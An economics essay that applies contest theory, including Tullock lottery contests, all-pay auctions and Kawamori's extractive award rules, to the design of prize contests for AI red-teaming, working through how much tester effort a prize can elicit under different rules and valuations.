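# Contest design for AI red-teaming: how much effort a prize can elicit, and whether knowing testers' valuations matters

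## Paid red-teaming as a contest, and the most effort a prize can buy

AI red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its vulnerabilities. A tester might look for a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its safety rules, or hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will later read and follow. Developers do some of this work themselves and pay outsiders to do more. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had over 100 external red-teamers test GPT-4 before its launch.

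Paying for red-teaming is awkward because nobody knows in advance how many vulnerabilities there are or how long it will take to find one. Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions in which everyone puts in effort but few win anything, addresses part of this problem. It gives exact results for how much searching a prize can elicit and how that amount depends on the rule for picking the winner.

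### Who pays for a search that finds nothing

If testers earn an hourly wage, the organiser bears the risk that they find nothing. A tester who spends forty hours on a model without finding a flaw is still paid for all forty. Payment for taking part in a project works in much the same way. OpenAI promises this kind of payment to members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts.

A bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report, moves that cost to the tester. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, a study of Google's programme, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) point out that no contract, explicit or implicit, covers the tester's time. A tester's earnings depend on skill, luck and whether there was a bug to find. Most reports to Google lead to no confirmed bug. The rewards can still be large. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000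 for an exceptional critical finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

In a contest the organiser fixes the prize money beforehand and testers compete for it. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. A contestant can lose in two ways, by finding nothing or by finding something and being worse at it than a rival. (A bounty has a bit of this too, whenever several testers chase the same flaw and the organiser pays only for the first report.)

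A contest appeals to organisers because they pay the same amount however many people search. But testers can estimate their chances of winning, and they will hold back effort that they don't expect the prize to justify. The model below describes how much they hold back.

### Efforts, odds and payoffs

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2001). Rent-seeking is spending by firms and lobbies to win privileges such as a monopoly. Tullock used a small game to show why competitors do not necessarily spend the privilege's whole value between them, as many economists had assumed they would. The same mathematics applies to a red-teaming contest, although the organiser wants more effort, while the rent-seeking literature treats the spending as waste that a sensible government would want to reduce.

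Kawamori (2020), in *Extractive Contest Design*, sets the game up in its most general form. There are *n* testers, at least two. Winning is worth *v*ᵢ to tester *i*, and this number is the tester's valuation. The organiser announces a contest success function, which is the rule that turns everyone's efforts into each tester's probability of winning. Each tester then chooses an effort *x*ᵢ of zero or more. Effort here means what the tester spends on the search, in money: hours at whatever they could earn elsewhere, plus computing bills and so on. The spending is gone whether or not the tester wins. If *p*ᵢ stands for the tester's probability of winning, the expected payoff is

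*p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ

or odds times valuation, minus effort. The probabilities add up to one, so somebody always wins. Testers care only about this expected payoff and have no particular dislike of risk. They also know one another's valuations, which is a strong assumption for strangers on the internet. Whether the organiser knows the valuations too is a separate matter, and much of Kawamori's paper turns on it.

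The contest success function can take almost any form. In a lottery contest, a tester's probability of winning is their share of total effort. Tullock (2005), in *The Rent-Seeking Society*, describes this as a raffle in which players buy as many tickets as they like and one is drawn from a hat, so each dollar of effort is a ticket. Tullock contests are a wider family in which the probability of winning is proportional to effort raised to a fixed exponent, and the lottery contest has exponent 1. In the all-pay auction, the extreme case, the tester who exerts the most effort is certain to win, and everyone bears the cost of their own effort.

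A tester's valuation of winning usually differs from the cash prize. Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026) count skill points and reputation as part of the reward in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, and a red-teamer may also enjoy breaking things. Suppose three testers compete for a cash prize of $4,000. Tester C wants only the money, so C's valuation is $4,000. Tester B would also gain reputation worth $2,000 to them, so B's valuation is $6,000. Tester A runs a security consultancy and expects a win to bring in $6,000 of new business, so A's valuation is $10,000.

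### When nobody wants to change their effort

To predict what testers will spend, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts in which no tester can gain by changing only their own effort. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) describes the first laboratory test of the lottery contest, in which two players competed for a prize of $8. In equilibrium, each player spends $2.

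Suppose the prize is $8 and your rival spends $2. If you also spend $2, you win half the time, so your expected winnings are $4 and your payoff is $2.00. Spending $1 lowers your chance of winning to one in three and your payoff to $1.67. Spending $3 raises your chance to three in five, but your payoff is $1.80 because of the extra dollar you spent. Your best choice is therefore $2, and the same is true for your rival.

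Both players would be better off if each spent $1, since each would then have a payoff of $3. But either could then raise their own payoff to $3.33 by spending $2. Nor can both stay at zero, because either could then win the whole prize by spending one cent. So together they spend $4 on a prize worth $8 to each.

### Why total effort cannot exceed the highest valuation

Replacing the lottery with another rule cannot raise testers' effort without limit. Kawamori's first proposition is that, in any Nash equilibrium under any contest success function, the testers' total effort is at most the highest valuation among them.

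The proof is short. Every tester has the option of spending nothing. A tester who spends nothing might still win, depending on the rule, and at worst walks away with zero. In equilibrium nobody can gain by switching to that option, so nobody's expected payoff is below zero. Hence for every tester

*x*ᵢ ≤ *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ

No tester spends more than their probability of winning times their valuation, so *x*ᵢ ≤ *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ. If *m* is the highest valuation, then *x*ᵢ ≤ *p*ᵢ × *m* for every tester. Summing over all testers gives total effort on the left and *m* on the right, because the probabilities sum to one. Total effort is therefore at most *m*, which is $10,000 for A, B and C.

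This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the rule, the number of testers or who knows what. It also holds if the organiser sometimes keeps the prize, because the probabilities then sum to less than one and the bound can only tighten. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, notes that *p*ᵢ can also be read as the fraction of the prize that a contestant receives. On that reading, the same bound covers a prize that several testers share, provided that half the prize is worth half as much to them.

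The proof assumes that testers can stay out without losing anything and that they judge their odds correctly. If they overrate their chances, their total spending can exceed *m*.

In some contests, including the all-pay auction, contestants choose their effort at random in equilibrium, because a rival could narrowly beat any predictable effort. The ceiling on total effort then applies only on average. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries show in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that total spending in a single run can exceed the value of the prize. In the all-pay auction this happens half the time with two contestants, and the frequency falls towards 44% as the number of contestants grows. An organiser who runs one such contest may therefore get more effort than the prize is worth, but can't rely on it.

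### What "maximal effort" refers to

The ceiling applies to the testers' total effort, so a rule can reach it even if most testers do nothing. For a rule to reach it with A, B and C, both inequalities in the proof would have to hold with equality. Every tester's expected payoff would then be zero, and only A could have any chance of winning, because the same chance is worth less to B or C than to A. A would therefore spend the full $10,000 and win for certain, while B and C would make no effort.

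The ceiling is also not directly tied to the cash prize. With a $4,000 prize, the organiser can hope for at most $10,000 of searching. The other $6,000 comes from A's expected consultancy business. If all three testers cared only about the money, the prize would buy at most $4,000 of effort.

Thach and colleagues defend maximising the sum of testers' efforts on crowdsourcing platforms on the ground that losing entries are useful too. For example, a client can combine several submitted machine-learning classifiers into one that beats them all. The argument seems at least as strong for red-teaming, since a developer can fix a vulnerability whether the winner or the runner-up found it. It is weaker if the organiser only wants to know the single worst thing that a model can be made to do. The sum also treats $10,000 of effort from one person as equal to $10,000 spread over ten, although ten people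 will probably try a wider range of attacks. An organiser who cares about variety should therefore be wary of a rule under which only A takes part.

### What the lottery contest yields with equal testers

The lottery contest is the natural benchmark, being the simplest rule under which more effort always helps. Start with *n* testers who all have the same valuation *v*, and write *X* for total effort. One more dollar from tester *i* raises that tester's odds by (*X* − *x*ᵢ)/*X*². The tester keeps adding dollars for as long as each brings back more than a dollar, and stops where

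*v* × (*X* − *x*ᵢ)/*X*² = 1

With identical testers everyone stops at the same effort *x*, so *X* = *nx*. Putting that in and solving gives

*x* = *v* × (*n* − 1)/*n*²

for each tester, and *v* × (*n* − 1)/*n* for all of them together. In the $8 example, *n* is 2 and the formula returns $2 each. Sheremeta notes that this equilibrium is unique, so the organiser need not worry about which of several outcomes the testers will settle into. For a valuation of $10,000 the numbers run as follows.

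| Testers | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 3 | $2,222 | $6,667 | $1,111 |
| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | $100 |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | $1 |

As the field grows, each tester puts in less effort, but total effort rises towards the ceiling without reaching it. With a large crowd of equal testers, a plain raffle therefore elicits almost as much effort as any rule could. However, a hundred people might not bother to spend $99 each for an expected gain of $1.

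### What it yields with A, B and C

Real testers differ, and then the raffle does much worse. The stopping condition is the same as before, except that each tester has their own valuation:

(*X* − *x*ᵢ)/*X*² = 1/*v*ᵢ

Add this up over the testers who spend anything, and call their number *k*. On the left, the *X* terms sum to *kX* and the efforts sum to *X*, which leaves (*k* − 1)/*X*. Turning the equation round gives the formula for total effort that Corchón derives:

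*X* = (*k* − 1) / (sum of 1/*v*ᵢ)

One has to check first who takes part. Suppose that only A and B compete. Their total is 1/(1/10,000 + 1/6,000) = $3,750. C's first dollar would then buy odds of about 1 in 3,750 on something that C values at $4,000. It returns about $1.07, so C comes in. Had C's valuation been $3,750 or less, C would have stayed out. With all three in the contest,

*X* = 2 / (1/10,000 + 1/6,000 + 1/4,000) = 2 / 0.00051667 ≈ $3,871

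The individual figures follow from the same condition, here rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Tester | Valuation | Effort | Probability of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $2,373 | 61% | $3,757 |
| B | $6,000 | $1,374 | 35% | $755 |
| C | $4,000 | $125 | 3% | $4 |

The lottery contest elicits $3,871 of effort, about 39% of the $10,000 ceiling. The shortfall of $6,129 has two sources, one for each inequality in the proof. The larger is the testers' expected payoffs, which total $4,516. Most of this goes to A, who can win well over half the time while spending far less than $10,000. The other $1,613 is lost because the prize sometimes goes to B or C, who value it less than A does.

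C adds hardly anything. The third tester raises the total by $121, from $3,750 to $3,871, and B even cuts back slightly in response.

Raising A's valuation does not increase total effort much either. If a win were worth $1 million to A, the ceiling would also rise to $1 million, but in the lottery contest C would drop out, and A and B together would spend about $5,964. The stopping condition implies that *X* equals *v*ᵢ times the probability that tester *i* loses, for everyone who takes part, so total effort is always smaller than the lowest valuation among the active testers. A has no reason to spend far more than it takes to outbid B, and B will never spend close to $6,000.

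A raffle makes poor use of the kind of tester an organiser would most like to have. It treats a dollar from A and a dollar from C alike, but a contest doesn't have to. Kawamori calls a contest success function *extractive* if total effort equals the highest valuation in at least one Nash equilibrium. It is also *strictly extractive* if this holds in every Nash equilibrium. Could an organiser write such a rule for A, B and C and collect the missing $6,129, and how much would the organiser have to know about them to do it?

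## Award rules when the organiser knows every tester's valuation

The organiser can collect the full $10,000 from A, B and C, and the rule that does it takes three lines. Kawamori constructs it for any group of three or more testers. The organiser picks a tester with the highest valuation, here A, and any two others, here B and C, and announces the following:

- If A spends exactly $10,000, A wins.
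- If A spends any other amount and B spends something, B wins.
- If A spends any other amount and B spends nothing, C wins.

To write this rule, the organiser needs to know who A is and how much A values winning, but doesn't need to know B's or C's valuations. A fourth or fifth tester could never win under it.

These strange award rules are meant to leave the testers with a single stable outcome. Under them, A gets nothing for $9,999 of work, B can take the whole prize with one cent's worth, and C can win only if both A and B fail.

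### Why A ends up doing all the work

Suppose A spends $10,000 and the others spend nothing. A wins for certain, with a payoff of zero. With any other effort, A would lose and get zero at best. B and C can't win while A spends $10,000, so they would lose whatever they spent. Nobody gains by changing their effort, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Total effort equals A's valuation, so the rule is extractive.

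The award rule is strictly extractive only if no other equilibrium has a lower total effort, so Kawamori checks the remaining combinations and shows that none is an equilibrium, because some tester would always gain by changing their effort. If A spends $10,000 and B or C also spends something, that tester loses money and would do better to spend nothing. If A spends any other amount and B spends something, B wins but could win just as surely with half the effort. If A spends any other amount and B spends nothing, C wins, but B could have won by spending $3,000, for a profit of $3,000.

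C matters only when nobody works. If B won in that case, B would be content not to work and A would have no way to profit, so all three could end up doing no work. Giving the prize to C instead gives B a reason to work.

Kawamori considers only testers who choose a definite effort, and leaves open whether testers who choose at random could create further equilibria. A short check outside the paper shows that they can't under this rule. A would randomise only between nothing and $10,000, because every other effort costs money and wins nothing. If there is any chance that A spends nothing, B can profit from a small enough effort, and an even smaller one would always be more profitable. B then has no best choice, so an equilibrium requires A to spend $10,000 for certain.

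### Two testers with different valuations

If C drops out, the organiser can still announce that A wins by spending exactly $10,000 and that B wins otherwise. This rule is extractive, since it has an equilibrium in which A spends $10,000 and B spends nothing. But it also has an equilibrium in which both spend nothing. B then wins for free and can't do better, while A could win only by spending $10,000 on a prize A values at $10,000, which would gain A nothing.

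Kawamori proves that no rule avoids this. If a rule has an equilibrium with $10,000 of total effort, zero effort must also be an equilibrium under it.

Total effort can reach the ceiling only if A does all the work and wins for certain, because the same chance of winning is worth less to B. So in the good equilibrium A spends $10,000, B spends nothing, and A's payoff is zero. If A could also spend nothing and still have even a small chance of winning, A would do that instead, because a small chance of getting $10,000 for free is better than zero. The rule must therefore award the prize to B for certain when both testers spend nothing.

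When both testers exert no effort, B wins the prize and cannot do better. A cannot gain by exerting effort either, because B also exerts none in the good equilibrium, and no level of effort gives A a payoff above zero there. Zero effort by both testers is therefore also an equilibrium, and it follows from the same facts that make the good equilibrium possible.

The argument assumes that one of the testers always wins. The difficulty goes away if the organiser may keep the prize, though this is outside Kawamori's model. The organiser can then use the three-tester rule and keep the prize when C would have won it. B again has a reason to spend something when A doesn't deliver, and the only equilibrium left is the one in which A spends $10,000.

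### Two testers with the same valuation

The impossibility proof fails at its first step when both testers value winning equally. If winning is worth $10,000 to each, total effort can reach $10,000 without one tester doing all the work, because it doesn't matter which of them wins.

Kawamori's proof for this case uses a rule under which each tester's chance of winning is proportional to the square of their effort, and each then spends half the common valuation. An all-pay auction with a cap at half the valuation gives the same result and is easier to check by hand. The higher effort wins, any effort above $5,000 counts as $5,000, and a coin toss breaks ties. In *Optimal Fair Contests*, Matt Thomas takes this device from earlier work by Che and Gale.

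If both testers spend $5,000, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of zero. A tester who spends less loses, and spending more doesn't improve the odds. No other pair of efforts is stable. When both spend the same amount below $5,000, either can win outright by spending slightly more. When one is ahead, the loser does better by spending nothing, and once the loser spends nothing, the winner does better by spending less.

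A strictly extractive rule exists for any contest with at least two testers, except when there are exactly two and they value the prize differently.

### Earlier rules built on the same offer

The idea of requiring the contestant with the highest valuation to spend all of it to win is older than Kawamori's paper. Glazer (1993), in *On the Incentives to Establish and Play Political Rent-Seeking Games*, studied why legislators set up programmes that encourage rent-seeking. As Kawamori describes Glazer's rule, two contestants have the same valuation, and one of them wins if they spend exactly that amount. Otherwise, the other wins.

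*Maximum efforts in contests with asymmetric valuations* (Nti, 2004) lets the contestants' valuations differ. In the best contest, the keener contestant wins by spending at least their own valuation, and the other wins otherwise. Nti describes this contest as equivalent to an all-pay auction with a reserve price, or minimum bid. In the auction, only A would be willing to meet a minimum of $10,000. Thomas points out that an organiser can reproduce the effect of any such reserve by promising the prize to the weaker contestant whenever nobody meets the minimum.

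*Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2018) extended the rule to any number of contestants and built it from two more familiar kinds of favouritism. A head start is a bonus that the organiser adds to a contestant's effort. A weight multiplies the effort, so a dollar from one contestant can count for more than a dollar from another. For A, B and C, the organiser would give B a head start of $10,000 and give B's and C's efforts a weight of zero. The highest score wins and A wins ties, so A has to spend $10,000 to match B's head start.

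All these rules are extractive, but none is strictly extractive, for the same reason in each case. If everyone spends nothing, the prize goes to a contestant who has no reason to start spending, and the keenest contestant can win only by spending the prize's whole value. For three or more testers, Kawamori's addition gives the prize to C in that situation, so that B has a reason to spend.

### What happens when effort comes in units

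When A stays out, B wants to spend as little as possible without spending nothing. The model has no smallest positive amount, so B can always do better by spending less. One cent is better than two, and half a cent is better than one. The outcome in which A stays out fails to be an equilibrium only because B has no best choice.

In practice, effort has a smallest unit, so suppose that testers can only spend multiples of $50, perhaps because the organiser logs work in half-hours and everyone's time is worth $100 an hour. Kawamori doesn't treat this case, but it can be worked out from the rule. Let B spend $50 while A and C spend nothing. B wins, with a payoff of $5,950. B can't spend less without losing the prize to C, and gains nothing by spending more. C can't win while B is working. A's payoff is zero, and it would also be zero if A spent $10,000. Nobody can gain by changing their effort,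 so this is an equilibrium, with a total effort of $50.

The original equilibrium also remains. The rule is still extractive, but no longer strictly extractive, and total effort could be either $10,000 or $50.

There is little reason to expect the testers to choose the outcome that the organiser prefers. A and C have a payoff of zero either way, while B is $5,950 better off in the $50 equilibrium. If the three can talk to each other, B can offer A a few dollars to spend nothing. Because A is indifferent, there is also a range of equilibria in between. For example, A might toss a coin to decide between spending $10,000 and spending nothing. B would still do best by spending $50, so this is an equilibrium too, with average total spending of $5,050.

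Under the original rule, whatever B and C do, A's payoff is zero whether A spends $10,000 or nothing, so A has no positive reason to take part. The theory still predicts that A will work, because otherwise at least one of B and C would always have a reason to change how much they spend. But even with perfectly divisible effort, if A spends nothing and B spends one cent, nobody could gain as much as a cent by changing. It is hard to believe that anyone would change for so small a gain.

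Economists have used this kind of device before in implementation theory, which studies what outcomes a designer can bring about by choosing the rules of a game. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux distinguish partial implementation, where only some equilibrium outcome has to be desirable, from full implementation, where all of them do. Extractive and strictly extractive rules differ in the same way. General results on full implementation have often relied on games that reward whoever names the highest whole number. Such a game has no equilibrium, because there is always a higher number, so a designer can attach it to any outcome they want to rule out.

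Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, calls these constructions "tail-chasing" and considers them a questionable basis for strong results. B's search for the smallest positive effort has the same problem, because B can always choose a smaller one. The half-valuation rule for two equal testers doesn't depend on this. If effort comes in $50 units, both testers spending $5,000 is still the only equilibrium in which neither randomises, because at any other pair of efforts at least one tester gains by overtaking, cutting back or giving up.

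### A slightly lower threshold

A simpler solution, which Kawamori attributes to Nti, is to set the threshold for the contestant with the highest valuation a little below that valuation. For example, A now wins by spending at least $9,900, and B wins otherwise.

If A spends $9,900, A's payoff is $100. Spending more reduces that payoff, and spending less means losing, for a payoff of zero at best. This holds whatever B and C do, so spending $9,900 is strictly dominant for A. B and C can't win once A has met the threshold, so they spend nothing, and total spending in the only equilibrium is $9,900. This equilibrium remains if testers can spend only in units of $50, and A doesn't have to know the other testers' valuations or guess what they will do.

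Kawamori objects that the rule isn't extractive, because total effort is now slightly less than the highest valuation. That is right by the definition, but giving up $100, or 1% of the ceiling, lets the organiser give A a reason to work. The strictly extractive rule offers A nothing and depends on B pursuing an amount that doesn't exist. The lower threshold seems clearly better in practice, though $9,900 is probably still too high, since people want some expected profit before they give up their time.

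Franke and colleagues show another way to remove the zero-effort equilibrium for the same sacrifice, without deciding ties in A's favour. With a sacrifice of $100, their formula gives B a head start of $9,500 and counts each dollar of B's effort as a twelfth of a dollar. In the only equilibrium, A picks an effort at random between $9,500 and $10,000. B spends nothing 95% of the time and otherwise picks an amount between zero and $6,000. A spends $9,750 on average and B spends $150, for a total of $9,900. A's expected payoff is still zero, so Nti's version gives A more reason to take part.

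With the threshold at $9,900, it doesn't matter who the other testers are, or whether there are any, because A doesn't care what happens to the prize after refusing, as long as A doesn't get it. The best contest for a fully informed organiser therefore amounts to a contract that offers A the prize in return for $9,900 of work. Franke and colleagues liken their rule to a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the strongest player.

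### Favouring some testers without excluding the rest

Some rules use the organiser's knowledge more than a plain raffle does but less than a single offer does. Franke and colleagues study head starts and weights in both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction. The totals below come from putting the valuations of A, B and C into their formulas and adding the kind of cap that Thomas analyses.

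| Award rule | Testers who do any work | Expected total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery contest | A, B and C | $3,871 |
| Lottery contest with the best weights | A, B and C | $4,516 |
| Plain all-pay auction | A and B | $4,800 |
| All-pay auction with a cap of $3,000 | A and B | $6,000 |
| All-pay auction with the best weights | A and B | $8,000 |
| All-pay auction with a head start of $4,000 for B | A and B | $8,800 |
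| All-pay auction with head starts, weights and ties going to A | A | $10,000 |

The organiser can run the plain lottery and the plain all-pay auction without knowing anybody's valuation. The other rules all depend on it.

The best weights in the lottery contest favour the weaker testers. A dollar of B's effort counts for about one and a half times as much as a dollar of A's, and a dollar of C's for about twice as much. C's chance of winning rises from 3% to 26%, and C's effort from $125 to $766. A and B spend almost the same as before, so the organiser's modest gain comes almost entirely from C. Head starts would not help, because a favoured tester in a lottery contest uses the head start in place of effort.

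Head starts are much more powerful in the all-pay auction. B's head start of $4,000 equals the difference between A's valuation and B's. A must spend more than $4,000 to win, and in equilibrium chooses at random between $4,000 and $10,000, spending $7,000 on average. B spends nothing 40% of the time and otherwise chooses at random between zero and $6,000, for an overall average of $1,800. C stays out. The organiser gets an average of $8,800 in total, most of the $10,000, and has two people searching instead of one 60% of the time.

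An organiser who is unwilling to favour any tester can use the capped auction, which treats all testers alike, although the organiser needs B's valuation to choose the cap. A and B each spend $3,000, and a coin toss decides who wins the prize. Thomas proves that, with two testers, no rule that treats them alike and always awards the prize can do better than the capped auction.

The proof uses the fact that under such a rule either tester can copy the other's effort and win half the time. Write *p* for A's chance of winning. If A can't gain by copying B, A's effort is at most B's effort plus $10,000 × (*p* − ½). B's effort is at most $6,000 × (1 − *p*), since B would not accept an expected loss. Total effort is therefore at most $7,000 − $2,000 × *p*. A wins at least half the time, because otherwise one of them would rather copy the other, so the total is at most $6,000. With equal treatment,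 the organiser therefore gets $4,000 less effort than with the offer to A. If A's only rival were C, the limit would be $5,000.

### What the single offer would mean for red-teaming

A developer who applied the theory fully would have one outsider probing the AI model and everyone else idle. Franke and colleagues note the trade-off between total effort and participation in general terms. It seems especially serious in red-teaming, because testers differ in what they think to try. If A specialises in instructions hidden in web pages, $9,900 of A's time may turn up little about how a chatbot behaves in long conversations. The weighted lottery elicits less than half as much effort, but from three people. The contest model measures effort only in dollars, so the organiser can't use it to decide which outcome is preferable.

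Kawamori's rule as written also requires the organiser to verify effort exactly, telling $10,000 from $9,999 and noticing whether B has done anything at all. Changing "exactly" to "at least" makes the rule less absurd, but the organiser still has to know whether A has reached the threshold. A will pass off $7,000 of work as $9,900 if possible. Hours and computing bills are easy to pad, and any noise in the measurement weakens A's incentive to put in the full effort.

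Even if the organiser could measure effort perfectly, A would earn the prize for working, not for finding vulnerabilities. If A's time is worth $100 an hour, A wins after 99 hours whether or not those hours turned up a flaw. A contest is attractive partly because the testers bear the risk of a fruitless search, but under the single offer the organiser bears it again.

The organiser still gets $9,900 of work from A for $4,000 in cash, because A also expects a win to bring in $6,000 of consultancy business. But clients presumably care about a win because they think A beat somebody. If they learned that the organiser had chosen the winner beforehand, the win might be worth no more than the cash to A, and B's gain in reputation would disappear too. A would then turn down the offer, and no rule could get more than $4,000 of effort in total from the three testers. The plain raffle, which is a real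 competition, gets $3,871.

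## How steeply effort should raise the odds when all testers value the prize equally

The organiser has to know what winning is worth to the testers to set the dollar figure in either the offer to A or the capped auction. If all testers value winning equally, the organiser doesn't need a dollar figure and only has to choose how steeply effort raises the odds of winning.

If testers want only the cash, they value winning at exactly the prize money, which the organiser knows. A common valuation is unknown to the organiser only if winning also brings every tester the same extra benefit. Suppose D, E and F compete for a cash prize of $4,000, and each expects a win to bring in $5,000 of future work. Each values winning at $9,000, but the organiser knows only that their valuations are equal, not how much the future work is worth to them.

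### What the exponent does

The exponent *r* of a Tullock contest sets how steeply effort raises the odds of winning. A tester who puts in twice as much effort as their only rival wins 67% of the time when *r* is 1 (a lottery contest), 74% when *r* is 3/2, and 80% when *r* is 2. As *r* grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which that tester always wins.

One more dollar from tester *i* raises that tester's odds by *r* × *p*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)/*x*ᵢ. A tester stops where the extra odds are worth exactly a dollar, which means that

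*x*ᵢ = *r* × *p*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ) × *v*

If *n* equal testers all spend the same amount, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Each therefore spends *r* × *v* × (*n* − 1)/*n*², and their total effort is

*r* × *v* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

This is *r* times what the same testers would spend in a lottery contest. It reaches the ceiling, *v*, when *r* = *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two testers, 3/2 for three and 10/9 for ten. This exponent gets closer to 1 as the number of testers grows, because a lottery contest among many equal testers already elicits nearly *v*.

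Kawamori credits this exponent to Michaels's *The design of rent-seeking competitions* (1988), in which a politician designs a competition for favours to collect as much as possible from the competitors. The valuation doesn't appear in the exponent because the odds in a Tullock contest depend only on the ratios between efforts. If winning were worth $18,000 to D, E and F instead of $9,000, each would spend twice as much and the odds would stay the same. The organiser does need to know how many testers there are to set the exponent.

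An even higher exponent can't push total effort above the ceiling, although the formula seems to allow it. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) discusses two players who compete for $8 with an exponent of 3. The formula has each player spend $6, for a total of $12, or 150% of the prize. But each would then win only $4 on average, for a net loss of $2, so either would do better by spending nothing.

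### Who takes part

When the exponent is above 1, an effort that satisfies the stopping condition may still be worse than no effort. The first few dollars hardly improve the odds, so a small effort loses money. If E and F each spend $3,000 and *r* is 3/2, a $100 effort by D returns only $27 on average. A tester's best choice is either a substantial effort or zero, so one has to compare the two.

Putting the stopping condition into the payoff gives *p*ᵢ × *v* × (1 − *r* × (1 − *p*ᵢ)). The payoff is negative unless the tester wins with probability at least 1 − 1/*r*. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses this minimum to work out how many contestants can be active at once. At an exponent of 3/2, every active tester must win at least a third of the time, so there can be at most three of them. At an exponent of 2, there can be at most two.

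Kawamori studies exponents of the form *a*/(*a* − 1), where *a* is any whole number from 2 up to the number of testers. The minimum probability of winning is then 1/*a*, so at most *a* testers can be active. This minimum helps explain each of the three results Kawamori proves about these exponents.

Every exponent in the family is extractive (Proposition 6). If *a* testers each spend *v*/*a*, together they spend the whole valuation. Each wins with probability 1/*a*, so each has an expected payoff of zero. The other testers stay out because each would face *a* active rivals, one more than an active tester faces, and the active testers only break even.

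The exponent 2 is also strictly extractive, whatever the number of testers (Proposition 7). At most two testers can be active. There can't be zero, because any tester could then win the prize with a tiny effort, and there can't be one, because a tester working alone would always want to spend less. So exactly two testers are active, and each wins half the time and spends half the valuation.

The other exponents in the family are extractive but not strictly extractive (Proposition 8), because there is also an equilibrium with only *a* − 1 active testers. Total effort in that equilibrium is *v* × (1 − 1/(*a* − 1)²), which is less than the ceiling.

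For D, E and F, who each value winning at $9,000, the equilibria in which nobody randomises are as follows.

| Exponent | Active testers | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected payoff of each active tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| 3/2 | 3 | $3,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| 3/2 | 2 | $3,375 | $6,750 | $1,125 |
| 2 | 2 | $4,500 | $9,000 | $0 |

When the exponent is 3/2 and only two testers are active, they behave exactly as they would if the third didn't exist. The third has no reason to compete. If that tester spent $3,000, for example, they would win about 30% of the time and lose $342 on average.

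There is some risk that the testers will end up in the $6,750 equilibrium. When all three work, each expects to gain nothing, so any of them could quit without being worse off. If F quits, D and E will each raise their effort from $3,000 to $3,375, and F will then no longer want to return. D and E are each $1,125 better off, and F is no worse off.

### A certain total or more people at work

With an exponent of 2, the organiser can count on $9,000 of effort, but from only two people. With an exponent of 3/2, three people may search, but the organiser may also get two people and $6,750. Kawamori suggests that an organiser who thinks the testers' efforts complement one another may prefer the largest possible *a*, and could recommend an equilibrium. That seems to fit red-teaming, where variety matters. The recommendation could easily fail, though, because every tester would be indifferent to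 following it.

With ten testers who each value winning at $9,000, an exponent of 2 leaves eight idle. With an exponent of 10/9, all ten spend $900 each in one equilibrium, and nine spend a total of $8,889 in another. Kawamori doesn't look at smaller groups, but by the same formulas, four active testers can also be an equilibrium. Each spends $1,875, for a total of $7,500, and a fifth tester who spent $900 would lose about $4 on average. A plain raffle has only one equilibrium, in which all ten take part and spend a total of $8,100. An organiser who chooses 10/9, the best exponent in theory, could therefore get less effort from fewer people than one who runs a raffle.

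An exponent slightly below *n*/(*n* − 1) may be a better choice. For D, E and F, the organiser could use 4/3, the exponent that would suit four testers. If all three work, each spends $2,667 and keeps an expected $333, for a total of $8,000 in effort. It is no longer an equilibrium for only two to work, because they would spend $3,000 each and the third could then make about $37 on average by spending $2,250. It follows from the analysis by He and colleagues that active testers with equal valuations always spend the same amount, so cases of unequal spending need not be checked. The organiser gives up $1,000 of effort but gets three active testers who each expect to profit.

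With an exponent of 2, the testers must also work out which of them should stay out, because any two of D, E and F can be the active pair and the rule doesn't determine which. If all three enter and spend $4,500 each, each wins a third of the time and loses $1,500 on average. The organiser could avoid this by inviting only two testers, since only two can be active under this rule anyway.

### When equal testers randomise

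If D, E and F cannot agree on who stays out, each might choose at random. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2015) reports that *n* equal testers have an equilibrium in which they all randomise in the same way exactly when the exponent is above *n*/(*n* − 1). For three testers the threshold is 3/2, so they have such an equilibrium at an exponent of 2 but not at 3/2 or 4/3.

Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2025) show in *From monopoly to competition* that the testers' expected payoffs are zero in such an equilibrium, so their expected total effort equals the common valuation. An exponent of 2 or more therefore elicits effort worth the full valuation on average, however many testers there are. Kawamori's guarantee that the total is always $9,000 holds only when the testers choose definite efforts rather than randomising.

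A single contest can turn out very differently from the average. Ewerhart proves that with two testers and any finite exponent above 2, each tester picks at random from an infinite list of amounts that approach zero. In Ewerhart's numerical solution for an exponent of 2.5 and a prize worth $9,000 to each tester, each spends about $5,003 with a probability of 89%, about $644 with a probability of 9%, and less than that the rest of the time. Neither chooses an amount between $644 and $5,003, because it would be too little to compete with $5,003 and more than is needed to beat $644. Both testers spend $5,003 in 79% of contests, and the organiser then gets just over $10,000 worth of effort. In the other 21%, the organiser gets at most $5,650.

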